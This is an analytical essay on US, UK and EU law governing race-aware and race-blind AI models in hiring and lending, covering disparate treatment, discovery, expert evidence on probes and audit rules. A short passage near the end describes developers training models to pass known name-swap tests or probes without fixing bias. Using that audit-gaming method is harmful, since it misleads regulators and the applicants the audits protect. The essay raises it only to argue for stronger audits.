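
If a Black applicant persuades a court that a learned g counts as race, the ruling also helps a white applicant who challenges a corrected model. The white applicant may even have the easier case, because someone deliberately sought the racial effect in her case.

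She might also invoke a 1991 amendment to Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or to use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The amendment does not cover age. Congress was reacting to how the Labor Department used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer people to jobs. The department ranked candidates within their own racial group, so a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. A federal appeals court has held that the ban applies even to an otherwise valid affirmative action plan.

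Scholars disagree about whether a screening model is a "test". Lohaus and colleagues think their two-headed network plainly breaks the ban on adjusting scores. Bent thinks the ban doesn't apply, because Congress used broader terms such as "employment practice" elsewhere in the statute and was debating ability tests when it passed the amendment. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, also sees room for that argument when a model relies on existing information, such as a CV, instead of marking answers to set tasks. If Bent and Kim are right, the ban is more likely to cover software that scores a timed puzzle than software that reads CVs. Even where the ban doesn't apply, an employer still has to satisfy Ricci.

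In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only public bodies, but the Court used Title VI to apply the same standard to private universities that receive federal money. The decision doesn't interpret Title VII, so it doesn't settle the applicant's case, but it weakens earlier defences of race-aware models. Pauline Kim's defence, for example, cites two older rulings in which universities successfully justified considering race.

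### When is a race-aware design lawful?

Bent assumes that a race-aware constraint is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. He suggests proving causation by switching off the constraint and rerunning the model. The white applicant with q = 2 would then score 6 instead of 4.5 and get an interview.

He doubts that the employer could meet Ricci's standard, because it would need strong evidence that its uncorrected model was unlawful. A model designed to identify good employees is arguably job-related. He thinks the better defence is affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed in United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979). In that case, Kaiser Aluminum reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce.

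Such a plan must address an obvious imbalance in jobs that were traditionally segregated, must not needlessly harm other workers, and must be temporary if it reserves a set number of places. Many employers could not show such an imbalance. Bent therefore proposes that courts also accept evidence that the uncorrected model would probably produce a disparity, but courts would have to adopt that change.

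Pauline Kim disagrees with Bent and would first ask whether a particular correction discriminates at all, which depends on when and how it takes race into account. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. An employer that removes those ratings from its training data is considering race, but it isn't basing a decision about any individual on race. White applicants may do worse as a result, but they had no right to the advantage those ratings gave them. Kim compares this to Duffy v. Wolle, in which a man lost a promotion after his employer advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The court held that having to compete with more qualified people was not an injury the law recognises.

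Pauline Kim also reads Ricci narrowly. In her view, it protected firefighters who had prepared for an announced exam, whereas job applicants have no comparable claim to be judged by a particular version of a model. But she thinks it is probably unlawful to transform scores by race so that each group passes at the same rate. The legality of penalties during training is less clear. They are more open to challenge if their only purpose is proportional results, and less so if the designers can explain what unfairness each change removes.

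Bent and Pauline Kim might therefore both expect legal trouble for the employer's 3q − 1.5g model. They disagree more sharply about causation. Pauline Kim says looking for the cause "inside the machine" is a mistake, because the legal question is what would have happened if the designers had not considered race. She argues that nobody can answer that question with certainty, since the designers might have built many other models, and even a different random sample of training data can change an individual's result.

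When Lohaus and colleagues retrained their network, 7% of its decisions changed, which supports her objection. But the objection is less convincing if the employer kept its old model and changed only the penalty, because the old model is an obvious baseline. An expert could also train 100 versions with the penalty and 100 without. If the applicant passed in 90 versions without the penalty and 15 with it, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. Pauline Kim would reply that lower odds of success do not amount to discrimination, and Duffy gives her some support.

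Lohaus and colleagues suggest a different defence: two people with the same uncorrected score may not be equally qualified. Suppose biased ratings had made every Black applicant's q one point too low. Adding the point back gives 3q for white applicants and 3q + 3 for Black applicants, or 3q − 1.5g + 1.5 as a single formula. That formula also passes two thirds of each group. An expert examining the model's internals would find the same dependence on race whether the employer had given Black applicants a bonus or corrected a measurement error. She would need evidence about the ratings to tell which it was. If the employer can predict performance without the biased ratings, removing them is legally safer than adding points back by race.

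### Can an employer choose the fairer model?

Pauline Kim's argument suggests that an employer may compare several models and pick one with a smaller racial gap. Banks and colleagues are less confident that the Supreme Court would agree. They describe an employer that finds a gap and either retrains its model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model that narrows the gap. They warn that a court applying the reasoning in Ricci could view either response as racial discrimination.

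Banks and colleagues find support for this prediction in Justice Scalia's separate opinion in Ricci, which said that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". A majority of the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time five weeks after its decision in Callais. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a neutral school admissions policy, but Justice Alito argued in dissent that such a policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial make-up. Banks and colleagues themselves oppose this approach and accept that courts could limit Ricci to exams that people have already taken.

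A ban on choosing the fairer model would be hard to reconcile with the text of Title VII, which can make an employer liable for refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that this rule works better for software than for people. An employer can't redesign how a manager thinks, but it can drop an input from a model, retrain the model on more representative data or replace it with a simpler one, then measure the effect of each change.

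Kim and Eisler expect worries about quotas to fade when courts rely on measured outputs to detect disparities. That seems too optimistic, because an employer that has measured a disparity still has to decide what to do about it. Its legal position is strongest if it chooses between equally accurate models before using either on applicants. The example that worries Banks and colleagues involves giving up accuracy, which makes it easier to argue that race was the reason for the choice.

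### Four corrections compared

The main corrections differ in when they consult race and in whether they treat individuals differently because of it.

| Correction | When it consults race | Does it treat individuals differently by race? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models by group outcomes | During testing, as group totals | Not by itself, but the chosen model might |
| Fairness penalty | During training, for each example | It can, if the network learns to infer race |
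| Group-specific cut-offs | At the decision, for each applicant | Yes, openly |
| Erasure at the time of decision | Beforehand, to find the race direction | No, if the edit removes only race |

Group-specific cut-offs are the hardest to defend in hiring, whether the employer knows each applicant's race or the model infers it. Pauline Kim thinks some other uses of race when making a decision may be lawful. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones, and a model that uses defendants' race could give it less weight for Black defendants. Kim wrote this before Students for Fair Admissions, and a court might now be less receptive to her argument.

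Only erasure is designed to remove information about race from the decision. It applies the same formula to every applicant, and the software needs no record of anyone's race. But people can still lose interviews because of it. Suppose the employer's original model computes 3q + 0.5g, and a white applicant has q = 1.9 and g = 1. She scores 6.2 and passes. If the employer sets g to its midpoint of zero for everyone, she scores 5.7 and fails.

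Whether she has a claim depends on which test a court uses. Under Bent's test, she lost the interview because of the correction, since she would have passed without it. Under a swap test like the one Lohaus and colleagues used, her race made no difference, because changing g no longer affects the score. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Under 3q − 1.5g + 1.5, a white applicant with q = 1 scores 3, the same as she would have scored without the correction, so she has no claim under Bent's test. But with a g of −1 she would have scored 6 and passed, so under the swap test her race did make a difference.

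Title VII forbids employers to reject an individual because of that individual's race, which fits the swap test better. The erasure applicant has lost only the advantage the original model gave her for being white. Her best argument is that the Court in Ricci condemned the city's decision to discard test results because of their racial effects, and her employer did the same with a score. The employer could answer that it changed the model before anyone applied, and that it removed race from the score instead of aiming for a particular racial outcome.

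That answer is accurate only if the edit is precise, because an edit that creates score differences between equally qualified applicants looks much more like the score adjustment that Congress banned. An employer that relies on erasure should therefore keep test results showing that equally qualified applicants of different races receive the same score. It should also expect that any group could object. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models favoured Black candidates and women, so those candidates would lose interviews if an employer erased race and sex.

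## Can a party obtain this evidence and have it admitted?

A US court can order a company to let the other side examine its model, but companies have several ways to resist. Whether a judge admits the results depends on what a party wants to prove with them. A probe alone is weak evidence that a model used race, but it is direct evidence against a company's claim that its software cannot detect anyone's race.

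### Getting access to the model

An expert who wants to probe a model or edit its activations needs either the weights or someone who will run the model for her. Vendors usually treat weights as trade secrets.

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant information from the other if it isn't privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. Trade secrets are not exempt, but judges usually issue an order limiting who may see them and how they may be used. In software disputes, such orders often let an expert read source code on a secure computer with no internet connection. But an expert can't learn much by reading a neural network's billions of weights, and has to run the model on thousands of applications and record its activations. A judge could order the lender to supply a secure computer powerful enough for this, or to run the expert's code itself and give the expert the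 output.

The lender may not have the weights. It may buy its scores from a vendor, and the vendor may send each application to another company's language model and get only text back. The applicant would then have to subpoena the model's developer, which could object that the burden of complying is out of proportion to a dispute about one loan.

The model may also have changed since the decision. Suppose the lender's model computed 3q + 0.5g when it gave the Black applicant 5.5 and rejected her, and the lender has since replaced it with one that computes 3q. An expert who tests the new model will correctly find that it ignores race, but that finding doesn't explain why the old model rejected the applicant. The expert needs the old model's weights, along with the prompt, the settings and the application as the model received it.

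A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic evidence that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. But unless the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can't tell jurors to assume it was unfavourable. A lender that overwrites its model in a routine update, before anyone has complained, probably hasn't broken this duty, though separate record-keeping rules may apply.

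A single product can also contain several models. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, in which Workday opposed group claims by job applicants. Workday told Judge Lin that the case concerns three tools, which two companies built and trained on different data. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Each customer decides which tools to switch on and how to configure them. Workday used these facts to argue that the applicants' claims are too different to try together, but they would also limit expert testimony. An expert who probed one tool would learn nothing about the other two, and a result from one employer's configuration might not hold for another's.

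### The Mobley ruling on bias tests

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in the Mobley case, ruled that Workday could withhold its own bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The tests were relevant, and Judge Beeler found that they had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, according to Favro in *AI Governance*.

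Privilege normally covers what clients and lawyers tell each other, but the Supreme Court held in Upjohn v. United States (1981) that it does not cover the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that a company can't make technical work privileged just by involving a lawyer. Judge Beeler replied that the lawyers' selection of data could reveal their thinking. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on Suboh v. BellSouth (2004), which protected a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, but not the raw data. Mobley's experts could therefore still run their own tests on the raw applicant records if they could get them.

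The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting applicant data. Judge Beeler also held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that Workday's contract makes each employer the owner of its data, so the employers may have to produce it if subpoenaed. But Maatman and colleagues report that some of the employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to agree on a solution.

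Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on June 24. The plaintiffs had asked for the data, code and results of bias tests, not the model itself, so Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, is misleading when it writes that they sought "the guts" of Workday's AI program. The published accounts of the ruling mention no request for weights or activations, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a claimant can obtain them. Its reasoning wouldn't obviously protect weights, since engineers train a model to make a product and not to get legal advice, but it could well protect the results of a probe that the company's lawyers had commissioned.

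The ruling gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. Houston Harbaugh advises them to have lawyers choose the data and methods from the start, and to keep these tests separate from any they run for regulators. A company that follows this advice can test whether its model detects race internally and withhold a bad result from applicants. It may also withhold the result from the engineers who could fix the problem, because Workday's claim of privilege rested partly on limiting access to people who needed the tests for legal advice. But some companies might not test at all if every bad result could be used in court.

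Workday also describes its testing in terms that sound less like legal advice. In a statement that Claims Journal published in June, it said it tests its products "rigorously" as part of a "Responsible AI program" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. However, Workday may run more than one kind of test, and Judge Beeler had already rejected an argument that it gave up its privilege by mentioning bias testing in a public fact sheet.

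The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on its own workforce and its federal-contractor compliance documents. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so Judge Beeler considered these documents relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities.

### Explanations and the burden of proof in Europe

Applicants can use EU data protection law to seek information before they sue. Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, points to two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 requires safeguards when a company makes certain important decisions solely by automated means, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

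In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must include. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

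An explanation of that kind resembles a paired-input test. It comes from the company and doesn't give the applicant weights or activations. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a different postcode would have raised her score, yet not mention, or even know, that the model had combined the postcode with other facts to form g. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but those reasons could leave out g in the same way.

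The burden of proof is a more important difference. In a US disparate treatment case, the burden of proving discrimination stays with the claimant throughout. Under EU equality law, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. In Danfoss (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that employees couldn't tell how their pay was set. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system wasn't discriminatory. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

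A lender that won't let anyone examine its model takes a similar risk. A probe result alone probably wouldn't shift the burden to the lender, because race may well be decodable from models that don't use it. It might do so if combined with unequal approval rates or a test in which changing applicants' names changed decisions. The lender would then need to show that race played no part, most obviously by running intervention tests on its own model.

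UK law also shifts the burden of proof, but an employer's failure to call witnesses doesn't always help the claimant. In Royal Mail v Efobi (2021), a Black postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. The UK Supreme Court held that he first had to prove facts suggesting discrimination, and that the tribunal was not required to draw conclusions in his favour just because the managers who rejected him had not testified.

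### Would a US judge admit a probe?

Evidence is relevant in federal court if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, so a probe result should qualify. But Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. If an applicant offered a positive result to prove that the model used race, a judge could reasonably exclude it. The result may barely change the probability that the model did so, but "the computer knew she was Black" sounds like an accusation. The danger is smaller when a judge decides the case without a jury.

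Evidence about AI in general is even easier to exclude. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, cites United States v. Peterson (2019) in discussing faked evidence. The defence in that case wanted to demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the demonstration because the defence hadn't connected it to Peterson's case. An expert who shows that language models often encode race, but hasn't tested the lender's model, would face much the same objection.

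Expert testimony must also satisfy Rule 702. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out this standard because many courts had been leaving these questions to juries.

The leading case on expert evidence is Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), in which the Supreme Court said that an expert's science must fit the question in dispute. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon can reliably testify about whether a particular night was dark, but that knowledge wouldn't help a jury decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night. A probe alone has the same problem when a party offers it to prove that a model used race, sex or age.

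Daubert also lists five factors that judges may consider. No leading case applies them to probes, but the likely result is fairly clear.

**Testability.** An expert can test on held-out applications whether a probe can decode race. The probe can't test a claim that the model used race, but an erasure test could prove that claim wrong.

**Error rate.** The court needs to know how often a probe can identify applicants' race from a model that ignores race, and nobody has measured that for lending or hiring models. A probe that identifies race correctly 95% of the time has a 5% error rate for applicants, which is a different number. For an intervention test, an expert could estimate the error rate by building 20 models that use race and 20 that don't, then asking a colleague to test them without knowing which is which. If the colleague correctly flagged 18 of the first group and wrongly flagged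 one of the second, the test would have missed 10% of the models that use race and given false alarms for 5% of the others. With only 20 models in each group, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

**Standards.** Neither probing nor editing has an official protocol, but a judge could ask whether the expert ran the usual controls, such as control tasks for a probe and random directions for an edit, and whether she fixed her choices in advance.

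**Peer review.** Researchers have published work on both probing and erasure for years. This may hurt a party that relies on a probe alone more than it helps, because the other side can quote papers such as *Amnesic Probing*. The literature on erasure is more helpful, but many of the papers that test hiring and lending models are recent, and some are only drafts.

**General acceptance.** Researchers accept probes as a way to find information in a model, but not as proof that the model uses it. Name tests are the most established method, and fair-housing groups have long used a similar test on landlords. Researchers also use erasure widely but still disagree about how to do it well. Acceptance matters most in states such as New York, whose courts still follow an older standard that focuses on it.

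An intervention test can therefore meet the Daubert standard, but a judge has to look at how the expert ran it. If the expert used a push of strength 40 and did not compare it with pushes in random directions, the test would be a poor basis for testimony about how the lender treats real applicants.

### Proposed Rule 707 would change little

Proposed Rule 707 probably wouldn't affect any of this. It would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, but decided not to publish the new draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult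 technology experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

An expert would normally present a probe in person, and Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin also says in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He thinks the gap in the rules is testimony from non-experts about an AI's output. Rule 707 might therefore matter if a lender's manager with no technical training read out a commercial bias detector's result. The rule presumably wouldn't cover the lender's loan decisions, because the applicant would offer them as the conduct she is complaining about, not as an expert opinion on her finances.

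Judges could still find the draft's explanatory note useful. It suggests asking whether anyone has validated a process in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to the system. An expert who found a race direction in a model's admissions decisions, then used it to testify about loans, would have trouble showing such validation.

### What the evidence is for

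A party has a much better chance of getting a probe admitted if it doesn't offer the probe as proof of use. It could instead offer the probe to rebut a company's own claim. In the statement that Claims Journal published, Workday said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The published accounts of the case don't suggest that anyone has probed Workday's tools, and some of the tools may not be neural networks. But if a company said this at trial about a model that an expert had probed, and meant that the model had no information about race, a successful probe would directly contradict it. The jury would need no further inference about use. The probe wouldn't contradict the company if it meant only that the model has no input field for race.

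The judge could tell jurors to consider the probe only for that purpose. Some might still treat it as proof of discrimination, so the company would have a good argument for exclusion if it withdrew the claim and admitted that race was decodable.

A party could also offer a probe to show what a company knew. A probe first run during the lawsuit can't show that the company knew the result when it rejected the applicant years earlier. An internal report from before the rejection could, if the people responsible for the model had read it. The report wouldn't have to be correct, because the party would be using it to prove that the company had received a warning. The content of the warning would matter a good deal, though. A lender that reads that its model can predict race has reason to investigate, but one that reads that its model takes points off Black applicants has been warned that something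 is wrong. The applicant may never see the report if lawyers commissioned it.

The easiest use of this evidence is to justify further discovery, because information doesn't have to be admissible at trial to be discoverable. But the applicant needs access to the model before she can probe it. She could start with a name test, or with a probe of the public model that the vendor adapted, and use the result to ask for activations from a few thousand applications. If race were decodable from those, she could ask the judge to let her expert run erasure tests. Proceeding in stages would also answer some of the vendor's objections about cost and secrecy.

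### How a defendant could use a negative result

The lender might offer its own probe that failed to find race. The lender's expert also has to satisfy Rule 702, and should show that the probe could have found race if the model had encoded it, for example by testing whether it detects a planted signal. Without such a check, a judge could fairly exclude testimony that the model "contains no information about race".

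An intervention test that finds no effect would be stronger. Suppose the lender's expert erases race from the model's activations for 300 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. With 95% confidence, the edit would change fewer than about 1% of decisions across all similar applications. That is good evidence for the lender if the edit really removed race. But 1% of 100,000 applications is 1,000, and the plaintiff's application may not be among the 300 tested, so the expert should test hers as well.

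A company can lose its privilege by relying on a favourable test in court. Judge Beeler rejected the plaintiffs' waiver argument partly because Workday had not relied on its tests in this way. Houston Harbaugh warns clients not to defend themselves with test results unless they are willing to hand over the data. A company that deliberately discloses one privileged test in a federal case may also have to disclose others on the same subject if fairness requires considering them together.

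A company could try to avoid this by leaving its old tests in its lawyers' files and hiring a new expert to run fresh ones. Either side could also have a consultant try dozens of probes in private, then ask the testifying expert to run only the one that worked. Federal rules require a testifying expert to disclose the data she considered, but they usually protect the work of consultants who don't testify. The other side should ask who chose the layer and the test data, and should repeat the analysis with different choices. To repeat it, they need access to the same model.

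## What do audit rules require, and should they require internal tests?

None of the main audit rules in New York City, California, Colorado or the EU requires anyone to look for race, sex or age in a model's activations. New York City requires pass rates by group, California treats bias testing as evidence in a lawsuit, and Colorado requires notices and records. The EU's main duty on bias concerns the data that developers use to train and test a model. Internal tests would help regulators mainly when unequal results have no obvious explanation. But a rule that penalised companies whenever a probe could recover race would probably do more harm than good.

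### New York City compares pass rates

Local Law 144 covers software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Under *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. In the rule's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white candidates (52%) and 170 of 390 Black candidates (44%), so the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

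The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race. In the same example, the ratio is 0.98 for women but 0.81 for Black men. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't have tested the claims of the people over 40 who are suing Workday. The rule also sets no minimum passing ratio. In another of its examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, and the rule doesn't require the employer to stop using it.

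An impact ratio also can't show whether a model used race. The 3q model, which ignores race, has a ratio of 0.50 because Black applicants passed at half the white rate. The 3q − 1.5g model has a perfect ratio of 1.00, although it scores Black applicants three points higher than equally qualified white applicants.

The city has struggled to enforce even this fairly simple requirement. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the responsible department mishandled complaints and reviewed compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

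### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on October 1, 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. An employer doesn't break the rules merely by not testing its software, but it will find it harder to defend itself. An employer that relies on privileged tests will probably have to disclose them. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, write that the rules "require" anti-bias testing. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) says only that a bias audit can help an employer, which seems closer to the regulations.

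The rules don't appear to mention activations or probes, but they define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected attribute. The lender's g would fit that definition if a court accepted that a variable inside a model can be a "characteristic". Employers must also keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

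Colorado has moved away from bias audits. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and to complete impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In May 2026 the state replaced the act with a narrower law that contains neither requirement. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

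The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending and insurance as well as hiring. A company that uses software to help turn someone down must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also offer a review by a person with authority to change the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind the software's output, but nobody has to disclose "model weights" for this purpose, so the law's mention of a model's internals mostly protects them.

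Two other parts of the law could still help an expert. Companies must keep records for three years, and these can include version numbers and change logs, which would help her identify the model that made a decision. Developers must also tell their customers about known limitations and risks. A developer that knows its model scores Black applicants lower because of their race would have trouble leaving that out. It's less clear that the developer would have to report a probe that detected race inside the model, since a model can encode race without using it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Applicants keep their rights under the state's discrimination laws, though, and a company can't defend itself by showing that it complied with this law.

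### The EU regulates the data first

The EU AI Act treats software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article doesn't mention activations, and a developer could examine its data thoroughly without examining the model's internals.

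These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an old model for years without having to comply with Article 10, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

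The closest the Act comes to white-box access is an annex on outside assessment, which lets an assessor see a trained model and its parameters, but only after other ways of checking have failed. The annex normally doesn't apply to hiring and credit systems, because their developers do their own assessments. Equality bodies have a more promising route. If the paperwork doesn't show whether a system discriminates, they can ask the national regulator to organise technical tests, and the Act doesn't limit these to inputs and outputs. The July regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", but only for systems the Office supervises.

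### Testing for race requires people's race

A probe learns from labelled examples, so an auditor needs to know the race, sex or age of many real applicants to train one. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 4,000 patients from each racial group. If 3% of a lender's applicants were Black, the lender would need about 133,000 applications to find 4,000 Black applicants. Many employers and lenders have no records of applicants' race, sex or age. Even New York's simpler audit leaves people of unknown race or sex out of its ratios and only counts them.

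In the EU, companies generally may not process "special categories" of personal data, which include race but not sex or age. A company can therefore train probes for sex and age under the ordinary data protection rules. For race, it can rely on *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, which the July regulation added. The Act previously made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends that exception to companies that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, so a bank that buys a model can now test it for racial bias. The article already applies, well over a year before the duties on high-risk systems begin.

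The exception has strict conditions, some of which make probing difficult. The company must show that it couldn't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. That will often be hard, because an expert can run a name test on invented applications, and Karvonen and Marks found their race directions using artificial scenarios, without data on anyone's actual race. The best argument for using real data is that tests on invented people may detect stereotypes but miss the cues in real files.

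The company also may not give "other parties" access to the data, and it isn't clear whether an outside auditor counts as one. It would be safest for the auditor to send the company her code and receive only the results, but then she has to trust the company to run the code properly. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the normal retention period ends first. This protects applicants' privacy, but it could prevent a later expert from repeating the test.

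The National Law Review reported in January that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is "strictly necessary". The final text does so, and it specifies that companies outside the high-risk category may test for bias but don't have to.

### Are activations themselves sensitive data?

Companies can hold sensitive information without having asked for it. In OT (2022), which concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. In Meta Platforms (2023), it applied similar reasoning to records of the websites people visit, and added that the rules apply even if the information is wrong or the company isn't trying to obtain it. In Lindenapotheke (2024), it held that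 an online order for medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

These rulings suggest that activations could be sensitive data if someone can use them to infer an identified applicant's race, and that this would be true even if the lender never wanted to know it. But no EU court appears to have decided the question, and the answer may depend on what happens to the activations.

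When an auditor's probe labels a named applicant as Black with a probability of 0.88, the label is an inference about her race and almost certainly falls under the strict rules. Activations that a computer calculates and discards within a second are at the other extreme, because nobody learns anything from them. Stored activations fall in between. Liu and colleagues point out that companies may keep them for searching or monitoring, and may give access to staff who aren't allowed to read the original documents. Those staff might then infer something in a patient's file. However, the probes Liu and colleagues tested did only modestly better than chance, so they revealed little about any one patient.

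If activations were sensitive whenever race could be recovered from them, a lender would need a special legal basis, such as explicit consent, every time it scored an applicant with a language model. Article 4a wouldn't provide one, because it covers testing for bias, not lending. The same reasoning would make many surnames and photographs sensitive too. A court might reasonably consider whether a company stores the activations and who could learn something from them. The law may also change, because the EU is still negotiating a separate package on data. Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

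### The case for white-box audits

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to a model's weights and activations. As Cyberey and colleagues summarise the argument, an auditor who can only submit inputs will find only the failures those inputs trigger, while an auditor with white-box access can search more widely and investigate what causes a failure.

In hiring, white-box access would help an auditor find cues she wouldn't think to test. She can easily swap names, but she may not guess that a model reacts to a particular sports club. With access to the model's internals, she can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the score. Security researchers already use gradients to find inputs that make models fail. An auditor could use them to find the phrases in a CV that affect the score most, then check whether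 those phrases are more common in one group.

Cyberey and colleagues add that developers can train a model to do well on the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. If every audit swaps names from the same list, a vendor can train its model to ignore those names. Internal tests make this harder, although a developer that knows which probe an auditor will use can train against it too.

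Cost is a serious objection to requiring internal tests, for regulators as much as for companies. Colorado gave its law department $46,190 and less than half a full-time post to implement the new act in its first year. That would pay for little expertise in neural networks, and New York City's experience suggests that regulators may struggle even with much simpler audits.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a secure connection or on the company's premises, so that the weights never leave the company's control. That works less well when a lender's vendor relies on another company's language model. The July regulation partly addresses this by requiring the original developer to give "targeted technical access" to a company that turns its AI system into a high-risk one. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly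 stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The most difficult objection is that researchers haven't agreed on how to run these tests or what result should count as a failure. Steering and output tests can even give different results about which group a model favours. A fixed pass mark would therefore seem more precise than it is. Regulators could begin by requiring companies to report results without setting a limit, as New York City did with impact ratios. If they collected results from enough models, including some known to ignore race, they could estimate each test's false alarm rate, which would also be useful to courts.

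### What should regulators do with internal evidence?

The simplest policy is to ignore a model's internals and test only its outcomes. An impact ratio measures what happened to people, anyone can check it, and it works equally well for a neural network, a scorecard or a human recruiter. State and local rules that measure outcomes become more important as federal agencies abandon disparate impact, and regulators shouldn't weaken those rules in exchange for requiring probes. But outcomes alone can't explain a disparity, and tests that change only the applicant's name can miss other cues, such as a college or a style of writing.

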